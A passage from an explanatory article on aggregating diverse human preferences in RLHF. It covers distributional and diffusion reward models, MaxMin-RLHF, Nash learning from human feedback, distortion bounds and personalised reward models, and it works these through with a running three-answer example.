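Predicting a range made the reward models safer only when combined with the cautious rule. Scored by the mean, both versions did worse than the ordinary model. With the cautious rule, the ten-level version made 25 mistakes, compared with the ordinary model's 47. The mean-and-variance version made 38, but with so few pairs, that difference from 47 could be chance.

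The ranges also showed that something was missing from the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between answers rather than from the width of each answer's range. For the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 with helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 with harmlessness labels alone, but 0.53 with the two kinds of labels mixed.

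Caution suits this case because most people would want harmlessness to act as a veto. If the hidden difference had been between annotators who like blunt answers and those who like gentle ones, the same rule would have marked down anything either group disliked. The experiment also stopped at the reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on the cautious scores would behave.

### Ranges with several peaks

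A normal distribution has one peak. If half of the raters give an answer 0 out of 4 and the other half give it 4, the peak will be at 2, a rating that nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes the single-peak restriction by using diffusion, the technique behind many image generators.

During training, a random amount of noise is added to a human rating, and a small network learns to predict that noise from the noisy rating and a numerical summary of the prompt and answer. To score a new answer, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise the network predicts in ten steps, which leaves a rating. The model draws 32 ratings for each answer, and different starting points can lead to different ratings. If some end near 1 and others near 4, the ratings form two peaks, and nobody has to specify the number or shape of the peaks in advance.

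Predicting a range takes little computation. An existing reward model with 7.5 billion parameters supplies the numerical summary and doesn't change during training. The added network has about 12 million parameters and took roughly an hour to train on one graphics processor, once the summaries were ready. Scoring an answer takes 64 milliseconds, compared with 39 for an ordinary reward model built on the same network.

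The main version trained on 569,000 examples with ratings for up to 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. Wang and colleagues compared its output with HelpSteer2-Disagreements, which contains the individual ratings that Zhang and colleagues published, here on a scale from 0 to 4. They measured the distance in three ways. The Wasserstein distance is how many points the predicted ratings would have to move, on average, to match the human ones. Jensen–Shannon divergence and L1 distance compare the probabilities at each rating, regardless of how far apart the ratings are. As a baseline, they predicted the same overall distribution of ratings for every answer.

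| Distance from human ratings (lower is better) | Diffusion model | Same prediction for every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Wasserstein | 0.804 | 1.030 |
| Helpfulness, Jensen–Shannon | 0.215 | 0.231 |
| Helpfulness, L1 | 0.907 | 1.012 |
| Correctness, Wasserstein | 0.846 | 1.019 |
| Correctness, Jensen–Shannon | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| Correctness, L1 | 1.006 | 0.994 |

The diffusion model did better than the baseline on all three measures for helpfulness, but worse on two of the three for correctness. The baseline is weak because it ignores the answer, so these results show only a modest ability to predict how people will disagree about a particular answer. However, each answer had only three to five human ratings, and even a perfect model could not match so small a sample exactly.

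The peaks become more common as disagreement grows. Wang and colleagues counted an output as having several peaks if its ratings fell into separate regions of the scale. For helpfulness, this happened for 37.6% of answers whose human ratings were at most one point apart, 55.5% of those with ratings at least two points apart, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The figures for correctness were almost the same.

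But 37.6% is a high rate for answers on which the raters nearly agreed. Overall, the model predicted several peaks for about 45% of answers, while only 28% had separate clusters in their human ratings. Some of the extra peaks may represent people whom a sample of three to five raters missed. Others may come from the sampling procedure. Wang and colleagues made the text influence the denoising steps seven times as strongly as normal, which moves the samples away from the distribution the network learned. They chose that setting because it ranked answers most accurately, which is a different aim from matching the spread of human ratings.

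### Disagreement or an unsure model?

A reward model's range can be wide for two reasons. People may disagree about the answer, or the model may have seen too little similar text to predict their judgments. More training data reduces only the second kind of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring a reward model's uncertainty, makes this distinction. Researchers usually measure the second kind with an ensemble, a set of reward models trained from different random starting points. The models' scores spread out where the data don't determine the score. Mean-and-variance models are meant to measure the spread in people's judgments. Siththaranjan and colleagues say their ranges have this purpose and would not shrink to a point even with unlimited data.

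With limited data, the same range can reflect both human disagreement and the model's own limits, as other experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest. They used the samples to estimate how likely it was that the losing answer in each decision deserved to win, then set aside the 30% of decisions with the most doubt. On competition mathematics problems, this raised the share of correct choices from 50.8% to 57.0%. People don't hold conflicting values about the solution to an equation, so the spread on these problems must come mainly from the model's limits. Wang and colleagues treat the spread as human disagreement in one experiment and as a warning of error in another. Both readings have some support, but an outsider who sees a wide range for a new answer can't tell which applies.

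Real disagreement has been hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could pick out the pairs on which annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models that give each answer a single score fell slightly below 0.5. The mean-and-variance method of Siththaranjan and colleagues reached 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2. But it did poorly at the basic task of choosing the answer annotators preferred, succeeding 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 66% and 68% for ordinary Bradley–Terry models.

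Zhang and colleagues improved the method by training on ties and on how strongly each annotator preferred an answer. They also let the scores of two answers move together during training, in proportion to the share of annotators who called the answers a tie. Accuracy rose to the level of the ordinary models, and detection improved to 0.615 and 0.582. The best result, 0.648, came from a model that predicted the probability of each rating from 1 to 5. The correction for ties can only make scores rise and fall together, so it wouldn't help with A and B in the running example, where one score is high exactly when the other is low.

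Results outside chatbots are similar. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.3 to 0.45 between predicted and actual variance on three datasets. Models that learned the whole distribution of ratings often did better than those that learned the variance directly, perhaps because the variance of a few ratings is mostly noise. In content moderation, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) reports that a model's confidence in a single answer misses human disagreement that shows up in the spread of its answers to several related questions.

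It is safer to measure the model's uncertainty and human disagreement separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the first with an ensemble and the second with several human ratings of the same action. The second measurement requires repeated labels, which predicting a range was supposed to avoid. Developers could collect them for a small test set, as with soft labels, and check whether the model predicts wider ranges for answers that divide annotators. Asking some annotators the same question twice would also show how much of the disagreement persists, using the method of Saravanan and colleagues.

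### From a range to a policy

Even a perfectly predicted range for each answer doesn't show who holds which view. In the running example, 55 people value A at 1 and the other 45 value B at 1, so a chatbot that knew its users could give everyone an answer worth 1. The ranges would be the same if 45 people valued both A and B at 1, 10 valued A at 1 and B at 0.5, and 45 valued A at 0 and B at 0.5. But then neither answer would give the last 45 people more than 0.5, and the best average a personalised chatbot could achieve would be 0.775. A developer looking at the ranges alone couldn't tell whether personalisation would satisfy everyone or leave almost half the users with a mediocre answer.

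Training the policy also requires a rule that turns each range into a single reward. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C a third of the time each, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the ranges come from the table of utilities. If the reward is the mean, the trained policy gives B 85% of the time, A 15% and C less than 1%. If the reward is the 10th percentile, it gives B almost 99% of the time and A and C about 0.7% each. This cautious rule uses the disagreement to nearly eliminate a contested answer, and gives the favourite of 55 people the same small share as an answer that nobody ranks first. It protects people from answers they would hate, but makes the chatbot's answers less varied.

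When Wang and colleagues trained a language model, they averaged the 32 samples and then the 19 qualities, so the policy received one number per answer, as in ordinary RLHF. The resulting model scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a general test of chatbots, while one trained with an ordinary reward model scored 73.6. That is some evidence of a better average score, but averaging had removed the peaks from the policy's training signal. In a separate test, they subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each mean when choosing the best of 32 answers to questions with checkable solutions. Accuracy rose only from 57.6% to 57.8%.

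Developers can also use the ranges outside the reward, to check the prompts in a test. WildBench is a test in which a language model judges chatbots. Zhang and colleagues used their five-level model to rank its prompts by how likely the answers were to attract both the lowest and the highest rating, then read the top 50. For 21 prompts, some chatbots had complied while others refused, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied. Another eight prompts were ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general tests.

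Saravanan and colleagues suggest a rule with three outcomes. If many people have no preference between two answers, the developer should ask for more information or let the system abstain. If people have lasting and opposite preferences, the system should personalise. Otherwise, it should average the votes. They tested the rule only on simulated data, and the developer still has to set the thresholds. A threshold or a percentile is at least a single number that a company could publish and outsiders could dispute. To check the ranges themselves, outsiders would need repeated human ratings of the same answers.

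## Choosing one policy by a different rule

A chatbot that gives everyone the same answers needs a rule for choosing them, even if its developers know a lot about the disagreement behind the votes. With a weak KL penalty, the standard method settles on the answer with the highest Borda score, which is B in the running example. Two other methods don't settle on B. MaxMin-RLHF trains the policy for whichever group is worst off, and Nash learning looks for a policy that no other policy can beat in a vote.

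### Why one reward cannot fit two groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) begin *MaxMin-RLHF* by arguing against the single reward model. In a population with several groups, the pooled vote share is a weighted average of the groups' shares, so it can misrepresent all of them. In the running example, everyone in the larger group prefers A to B and nobody in the smaller group does. The pooled share of 55% is 45 points from the larger group's share and 55 points from the smaller group's.

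The parameters $\phi$ that fit the pooled votes therefore differ from the parameters $\phi_u$ that would fit group $u$ alone. For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, Chakraborty and colleagues give a minimum for the difference:

$$\|\phi-\phi_u\|\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-w_u)}{4D}$$

Here $w_u$ is the group's share of the population, $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the features, and $\varepsilon$ measures how unusual the group's votes are. With two groups, $\varepsilon$ is the difference between their vote shares. The mismatch is therefore greatest for small groups with distinctive preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues also show that such a group gets less reward from the shared policy than from a policy made for it alone, and they call this an impossibility result.

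That name overstates what they prove. When two groups want different policies, any shared policy, including the one MaxMin-RLHF produces, must give at least one group less than it could have had on its own. The argument doesn't show how to divide that loss, so Chakraborty and colleagues use the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which is to make the worst-off members of a society as well off as possible.

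### Sorting annotators into groups

The method needs to know who belongs to which group, and it can work this out from people's choices. The developer fixes the number of groups and gives each one its own reward model. The algorithm then alternates between two steps. It assigns each annotator $h$ to the reward model under which that person's choices were most likely:

$$u(h)=\arg\max_{u}\prod_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D_h}\sigma\big(r_u(x,y^+)-r_u(x,y^-)\big)$$

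where $D_h$ is the set of comparisons that $h$ made. Next, it retrains each reward model on the comparisons of the people assigned to it, using the usual loss. Retraining can change which model fits a person best, so the algorithm repeats both steps until the results settle.

Suppose one reward model initially scores A slightly higher than B, and the other scores B slightly higher than A. When the 100 annotators compare A with B, the 55 who prefer A go to the first model and the 45 who prefer B go to the second. After each model is retrained on all of its annotators' comparisons, the first ranks the answers A, B, C and the second ranks them B, C, A, and no annotator switches models again.

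This works only if the dataset links several comparisons to each person. With only one comparison per person, the algorithm would sort 100 people into two groups even if they had all answered by tossing a coin. It also returns as many groups as the developer asked for, whether or not the population contains that many.

### Training for the worst-off group

With a reward model for each group, the training objective becomes

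$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At each step, the algorithm calculates the average reward each group gets from the current policy, picks the group with the lowest average, and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

In the running example, a policy that gives A with probability $a$ and B otherwise is worth $0.5+0.5a$ to the 55 people and $1-a$ to the 45. When $a$ is above $1/3$, the 45 are worse off and training moves the policy towards B; when $a$ is below $1/3$, the 55 are worse off and training moves it towards A. At $a=1/3$, both groups get $2/3$. The policy never gives C, because both groups prefer B.

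The sizes of the groups don't affect this result. With 99 people in one group and one in the other, the policy would still give A a third of the time. This protects small minorities, but it also gives great influence to anyone with unusual tastes who is alone in a group. If a 101st annotator values C at 1 and the other answers at 0, and the algorithm puts that person in a third group, the policy gives C 44% of the time, A 33% and B 22%, and every group gets 0.44. C becomes the most common answer even though only one of the 101 annotators ranks it first.

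Like the cautious percentile rule for predicted ranges, this rule needs a common zero for everyone's scores, which comparisons don't provide. The developer has to choose that zero, and the choice can determine the outcome. For example, if all of the smaller group's scores were 1 higher, the policy would give A every time.

### Group sizes and win rates

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method by training GPT-2 to write film reviews. In their simulated data, 80% of annotators preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. With a single reward model, the trained policy wrote positive reviews that were too long for the minority. With MaxMin-RLHF, it wrote short, positive reviews. This is an easy case because a review can be both and neither group minded what the other wanted, whereas in the running example no answer is everyone's favourite.

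A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each of three pairs of groups with different preferences, GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators, 30 from each group. The sorting algorithm put every simulated annotator in the correct group after four rounds. For comparison, the researchers trained single reward models on mixtures in which one group outnumbered the other by up to ten to one. The table shows the accuracy of those reward models for one pair of groups, and how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's, averaged over the three pairs.

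| Training | Reward accuracy, larger group | Reward accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| One reward, groups 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| One reward, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 56.6% | 57.2% |

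When the larger group outnumbered the smaller ten to one, the single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices less accurately than guessing would, and the policy trained on it served that group worse than the original model had. The larger group hardly benefited from being larger. A single reward model can therefore harm a minority considerably with little benefit to the majority.

The case for MaxMin-RLHF itself is weaker. Its reward models were trained on data from 30 users in each group, so the closest comparison is the 1:1 row, where its advantage is 1.4 points for one group and 4.3 for the other. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points before averaging. The experiment also didn't show whether the algorithm could learn what a group wants when that group supplies one tenth of the data.

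### When the worst-off group is small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The policy served smaller minorities worse, and a minority needed a share of about 20% to come near parity with the majority. The training rule ignores group size, but group size still affects the reward models, because each learns only from its own group's comparisons. The bound on a reward model's error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If a group supplies 5% of the data, its bound is therefore about 4.4 times as large as the bound for the group supplying the other 95%. The rule then focuses training on a group whose preferences the reward model has learned inaccurately.

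Mukherjee and colleagues let all groups share a layer of the reward model that turns features of an answer into a few common traits. Only the weights on those traits differ between groups, so a small group needs less data. They report win rates up to 20% higher than MaxMin-RLHF on tasks that included dialogue and mathematical reasoning, with the largest advantage for small minorities.

Using a separate reward for each group can also reverse which group is served best and which is served worst. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) measures how often a model agrees with each group's judgments. Under standard RLHF, agreement was highest for the majority, at 56.2%, and lowest for one of the minorities, at 40.3%. With separate rewards, agreement rose to 73.1% for that minority and to 63.5% for the majority, which now had the lowest agreement of any group. The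 gap between the highest and lowest groups fell from 15.9 points to 9.6.

Attending only to the worst-off group has another drawback, because each update ignores what the other groups want. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compares this rule with a plain average and with a compromise that counts every group but gives more weight to those with lower past rewards. A group whose past reward is 0.1 lower than another's, on a scale from 0 to 1, gets 2.7 times the weight. The groups were countries or sections of the American public, and the three models had at most 3 billion parameters. Compared with averaging, the compromise improved the worst-off group's result by up to 28%, and in most tests it kept a higher overall average than the worst-off rule. The rewards came from a model that predicts each group's survey answers, so these gains are in agreement with predicted answers rather than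 with people themselves.

The compromise is harder to explain to an outsider than the worst-off rule, which can be stated in one sentence. The compromise changes its weights at every step and switches to a plain average once the groups' rewards are nearly equal.

### A game between two policies

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs no groups. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers as input and predicts the vote share between them. Because the preference model doesn't have to place answers on a single scale, it can reproduce all three vote shares in the running example, which no set of scores can. Its prediction for A against B also doesn't depend on which other answers were in the training data, at least with unlimited data, whereas a fitted reward does.

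Two players then each choose a policy. A random person sees one answer from each policy and votes, and each player wants to win the vote as often as possible. The method looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result against any opponent:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that the person prefers the answer from $\pi$. An opponent can always copy $\pi$ and win half the time, so no policy can guarantee more than 50%. The solution guarantees exactly that. If both players use it, neither can gain by changing policy, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

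Voting theorists had already studied this solution as the maximal lottery, the mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. Germain Kreweras introduced it in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that Nash learning leads to the same mix if people who are indifferent choose at random.

In the running example, A beats both B and C by 55 votes to 45. Any mix that contains B or C loses on average to a policy that always gives A, so the maximal lottery assigns all its probability to A. The next table compares this result with those of the other two rules, all without a KL penalty.

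| Rule | Policy | Value to the 55 | Value to the 45 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | always B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.725 |
| Worst-off group | A one third, B two thirds | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Nash learning | always A | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |

The preference model represents the 55–45 split perfectly, but the split's size doesn't affect the policy. As with majority labels, the result would be the same for a split of 51–49 or 95–5. Of the three rules, Nash learning is the worst for the 45 people and also gives the lowest average.

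A KL penalty softens this, as it does in the standard method. If the starting model gives each answer a third of the time and the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.1, the equilibrium policy gives A 55% of the time, B 41% and C 4%. At $\beta=0.01$ it gives A almost 99% of the time. Much of the variation at $\beta=0.1$ comes from the starting model, so it is weak evidence of what the 45 people want. These penalty strengths aren't comparable with those in the standard method, because the payoff here is a probability.

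### Majority cycles

The outcome is different in a Condorcet cycle, where no answer beats all the others. Suppose 40 people rank the answers A, B, C, 35 rank them B, C, A, and 25 rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. A policy that always gave A would lose to one that always gave C, which would lose to one that always gave B, which would lose to the first.

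Only a mix is safe from defeat. The maximal lottery gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Against this mix, an opponent that always gives A loses to C more often than it wins, but it makes up for this against B and breaks even overall. Opponents that always give B or always give C also break even.

C appears more often than B because it is the answer that beats A, even though B is the first choice of 35 people and C of only 25. The method keeps several answers so that no rival can exploit the policy, and their proportions can poorly reflect how many people favour each one.

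Munos and colleagues present the mixing as a better match for diverse preferences. In their example, the preferences of three types of people form a cycle among three answers. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the Nash policy gives two answers 35% of the time each and the third 30%. A reward-maximising policy would always give the same answer, and could switch to another after a tiny change in the population. The Nash policy changes only gradually inside a cycle, as they note, but not in the running example, where moving six people from the larger group to the smaller one would switch it from always A to always B.

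*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tests this behaviour by asking Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to name a favourite colour after training on 2,048 comparisons from simulated people. When three in five ranked blue first but red had the highest Borda score, standard RLHF made the model answer "red" almost every time, while a self-play method related to Nash learning made it answer "blue". Removing green from the options changed the answer under standard RLHF to "blue" and left the answer under self-play unchanged. When preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, the model trained with self-play gave each colour about a third of the time, while the one trained with standard RLHF always answered "green".

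Language models produce many versions of the same answer, so stability when an option disappears is an advantage for them. Exact duplicates don't change how often a maximal lottery gives each distinct answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates can change these frequencies, however similar they are. One reason is that the method responds to which side of 50% an answer falls on, and a small change of wording could turn a 50.1% majority into a 49.9% minority.

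### Training by self-play

With three answers, a computer can find the maximal lottery by linear programming. A language model has too many possible answers for this, so Munos and colleagues train the policy by comparing its answers with an opponent's. At each step, the policy and the opponent each write an answer, and the preference model estimates the share of votes the policy's answer would win. Training raises the probability of that answer if the share is more than half and lowers it otherwise, subject to the KL penalty.

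A policy trained against its current self can circle endlessly, like players of rock, paper, scissors who keep switching to the move that beats the last one. A classical remedy is to train against the average of all past policies, but storing many copies of a large language model takes too much memory. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, uses a single opponent that blends the current policy with the starting model. They prove that the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps. The proof assumes that the policy can set the probability of every answer separately, which a neural network can't do.

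Munos and colleagues tested the algorithm on summarising text, with PaLM 2, a large language model, as the judge. When the starting model had a weight of one eighth in the blend, the trained model's summaries beat those of an RLHF-trained model 60% of the time. Pure self-play won 49% of the time, and training against the fixed starting model won 15%. They warn against using these results to rank their approach against RLHF, because they didn't tune each method separately and the results also depend on the quality of the preference and reward models. The test also measured only which summaries the judge preferred, not whether the policy kept more than one kind of summary.

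Self-play takes more compute than standard training because every update needs an answer from an opponent as well as one from the policy. The labels cost no more, since a preference model learns from the same anonymous comparisons as a reward model. Ranking many finished answers is slower with a preference model because it compares them in pairs. Ranking 32 answers takes 496 pairwise predictions, compared with 32 scores from a reward model.

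### How much average welfare a rule can lose

Nash learning loses less in the worst case than the standard method does, despite its low average in the running example. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the two methods by their distortion, a measure from voting theory. Distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the trained policy achieves, using the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 2 means that it can miss half of the achievable average.

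They assume that each person's utilities $u$ lie between 0 and 1, and that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$. The number $\eta$ measures how reliably people pick what they like more. (Gölz and colleagues write it as $\beta$.) With unlimited data, Nash learning has a distortion of exactly

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is about $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. For the standard method without a KL penalty, the distortion is at least about $\eta$ for large $\eta$ and at most the square of the formula above.

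| $\eta$ | How often a person picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for the standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable annotators make the problem worse, because they make fewer of the noisy choices that reveal how strongly people feel.

The proof for Nash learning is short. For any two utilities between 0 and 1, the curve $\sigma$ lies below a straight-line bound:

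$$\sigma\big(\eta(u-u')\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\eta\,(L\,u-\ell\,u'),\qquad L=\tfrac14,\quad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\eta)-\frac12}{\eta}$$

Let $u$ be a person's utility for an answer from the Nash policy and $u'$ their utility for an answer from the best possible policy. No policy beats the Nash policy in a vote, so the left side, averaged over people and answers, is at least zero. The right side must then be at least zero too, so the Nash policy's average utility is at least $\ell/L$ of the best policy's. The distortion is therefore at most $L/\ell$, which equals the formula above. The limit for the Borda count is the square of this because its proof uses the straight-line bound twice.

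No rule can do better in the worst case if each person supplies one comparison. For example, let $\eta=5$, with 2.5% of people valuing one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The 2.5% almost always vote for the special answer, the rest vote against it slightly more often than not, and every pair splits about 50–50. No rule can therefore identify the special answer from the votes, even though it is worth about 0.025 on average and each of the others slightly less than 0.01, a ratio of about 2.5. With several comparisons from each person, a rule could detect that the same few people almost always pick it. Nash learning uses only the pooled shares, so its worst-case limit would not change.

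A KL limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model does not change the bound for Nash learning, as long as the policy is compared with others under the same limit. With the standard method, such a limit can let the distortion grow exponentially with $\eta$. In Gölz and colleagues' construction, nearly all comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model almost never gives. The other two answers are therefore scored almost entirely on how they do against the popular one, not against each other. The policy can only shift probability between those two, and it moves toward the one that a tiny minority loves. Developers usually collect comparisons between the model's own answers, which makes such a mismatch less likely, and Gölz and colleagues do not settle how large the standard method's distortion can be without it.

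These bounds don't determine which rule suits a particular population. In the running example, annotators always pick what they prefer, so $\eta$ and both bounds are infinite. The standard method happens to find the best average there, while Nash learning misses it by a factor of 1.32.

### A guarantee for every group

Distortion is an average over everybody, and a good average can hide a group that does badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) looked for such groups in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, using ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They generated one comparison per person from the ratings, learned a mix of coffees to serve, and calculated how much better each of six overlapping groups would have done with its own best fixed mix. The groups were the whole population and others based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children, and working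 from home.

For the group that did worst under Nash learning, the best fixed mix would have been 1.28 times as good. The corresponding figure for serving the four coffees at random was 1.12. Compared with random service, Nash learning raised the average for the whole population but lowered it for several groups.

Brodkey and colleagues' own algorithm reduced the figure to 1.08 by serving different mixes to different people. It keeps one mix for each group and blends the mixes of all the groups a person belongs to. After each comparison, it gives more weight to a group whose mix would have done better than the blend. The algorithm guarantees for every group at once that no fixed mix wins by much in a vote among the group's members. This gives each group the same distortion bound that Nash learning has for the whole population.

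The amount of data the method needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it also grows in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. If the smallest group makes up 1% of the population, the method needs about ten times as many annotators overall as it would if that group made up 10%. The developer must name the groups beforehand and know which ones each user belongs to. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups for the coffee experiment by judgment after looking at a tenth of the data. The experiments involved choosing among four coffees and among six written answers to one question, so they don't show what the method would require for a language model that writes its own answers.

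### What outsiders could check

Both rules are easier to state than the standard method's rule. A company could say that it trains its chatbot for the group that is currently worst off, or that no other chatbot's answers would win more than half the votes against its own. Most readers would understand either statement and could object to it.

For MaxMin-RLHF, the sentence leaves out the decisions that matter most, so a company would also have to publish the number of groups, their sizes, and how it set the zero of each group's rewards. With one group, the method reduces to standard RLHF and gives B. With two groups, it gives A a third of the time, and with a group of one it can make C the most common answer. If an algorithm infers the groups from choices, the groups have no names, so people couldn't easily tell which one is supposed to represent them. Each added group also costs money because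 it needs a reward model and enough comparisons to train it.

Nash learning leaves the developer fewer such choices. Anyone with the vote shares among a fixed list of answers can calculate the maximal lottery and compare it with the chatbot's answers. For answers outside the list, the votes come from the preference model, so an outsider would need access to that model or new human votes to check them.

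## Giving each person a reward built from shared parts

A developer can adapt the chatbot to each user instead of choosing one policy for everybody. In the running example, everyone could then get their favourite answer. But the developer has to learn a separate reward for each person from the few comparisons that person makes.

### Too many weights for too few choices

Suppose the developer freezes an existing reward model and uses it only to turn each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. The simplest personal reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, which means learning 4,096 weights per person. The median PRISM participant made only 19 comparisons, so many different sets of weights fit all of that person's choices but rank new answers differently. Training a full reward model for each person would make this worse and would also require storing billions of parameters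 per user.

Recommender systems avoid the problem by assuming that tastes follow a few common patterns. A film service can learn from all its viewers what makes a film funny or frightening, and then needs only a couple of numbers to describe how much one viewer likes each. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, apply this idea to reward models. In a table with a row for each person and a column for each item, they assume that every row is a mixture of the same $K$ basic rows. A language model can write far too many answers to list in a table, so $K$ base rewards, which can score any answer, replace the basic rows:

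$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}\,b_k(x,y)$$

Here $b_k$ is a base reward that everyone shares, and $w_{u,k}$ is the weight that person $u$ gives it. Everyone's comparisons help train the base rewards, and each person's own comparisons only have to determine their $K$ weights.

In the running example, one base reward could give A, B and C the larger group's utilities (1, 0.5 and 0) and another the smaller group's (0, 1 and 0.5). Someone with weight $w$ on the first and $1-w$ on the second ranks the answers A, B, C if $w$ is above 2/3, and B, C, A if it is below 1/3. In between, the ranking is B, A, C, which none of the 100 annotators gave. Asking a new person to compare A with B and A with C is therefore enough to tell which of these three rankings fits them. But B scores higher than C under both base rewards, so no mixture can describe someone whose favorite is C.

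### A hidden description of the user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use a more flexible design. They describe each person by a hidden list of numbers, $z$, and train two networks together. The first, called the encoder, estimates $z$ from a few of the person's comparisons. It summarises each compared pair and then combines the summaries into a normal distribution over $z$, which is wide when the comparisons reveal little. The second network takes an answer's embedding and a random draw of $z$ and returns a score, $r(x,y,z)$. The training objective is

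$$\max\;\mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_h)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z)-r(x,y^-,z)\big)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

where $D_h$ is a sample of annotator $h$'s comparisons, $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p$ is a fixed distribution chosen in advance. The first term favours descriptions that help predict the same person's choices. The second keeps everyone's description close to $p$, so that the score network practises on the whole range of $z$ and can cope with new people.

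The developer stores only the description $z$ for each user and chooses its length. Adding a new user requires no training, because one pass through the encoder produces their $z$.

The scores still have no common scale. Poddar and colleagues found that the gaps between answers' scores varied widely from one $z$ to another, which made it hard to train a single policy for everyone. They replaced each answer's score with the average probability that the person would prefer that answer to others. This is a Borda score calculated from one person's predicted votes, and it lies between 0 and 1 for everyone.

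### An ideal point

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, place people and answers in the same space. They start from the ideal point model, which Coombs proposed in 1950, where a person likes an option more the closer it lies to their own ideal:

$$r_u(x,y)=-\big\|f(x,y)-f(a_u)\big\|^2,\qquad a_u=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}\,p_k$$

Everyone shares the network $f$, which maps answers and ideal points into the space. The ideal point $a_u$ is a mixture of $K$ prototypes $p_k$, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. (Chen and colleagues leave out the minus sign and treat smaller values as better.) Once the shared parts are trained, $K$ numbers again describe each person.

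A reward based on distance from an ideal point can describe someone who wants a moderate amount of a feature. If length were the only feature, a weighted sum could describe only people who always want longer answers or always want shorter ones. With a distance-based reward, someone whose ideal is 200 words prefers 250 words to either 100 or 400. The running example fits on a line, with A at 0, B at 1 and C at 2. An ideal point at 0 gives the larger group's ranking, and one at 1.3 gives the smaller group's.

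In a second version of PAL, the ideal depends on the prompt, so a person can want a brief reply about train times and a long one about history:

$$r_u(x,y)=\Big\langle f(y),\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}\,g_k(x)\Big\rangle$$

Each $g_k$ turns a prompt into a prototype of the ideal answer. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Bose and colleagues point out that this is a special case of the weighted sum of base rewards.

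### A shared basis

LoRe, which is short for low-rank reward modelling, is the simplest of the three designs. Its reward is

$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^\top V\,w_u$$

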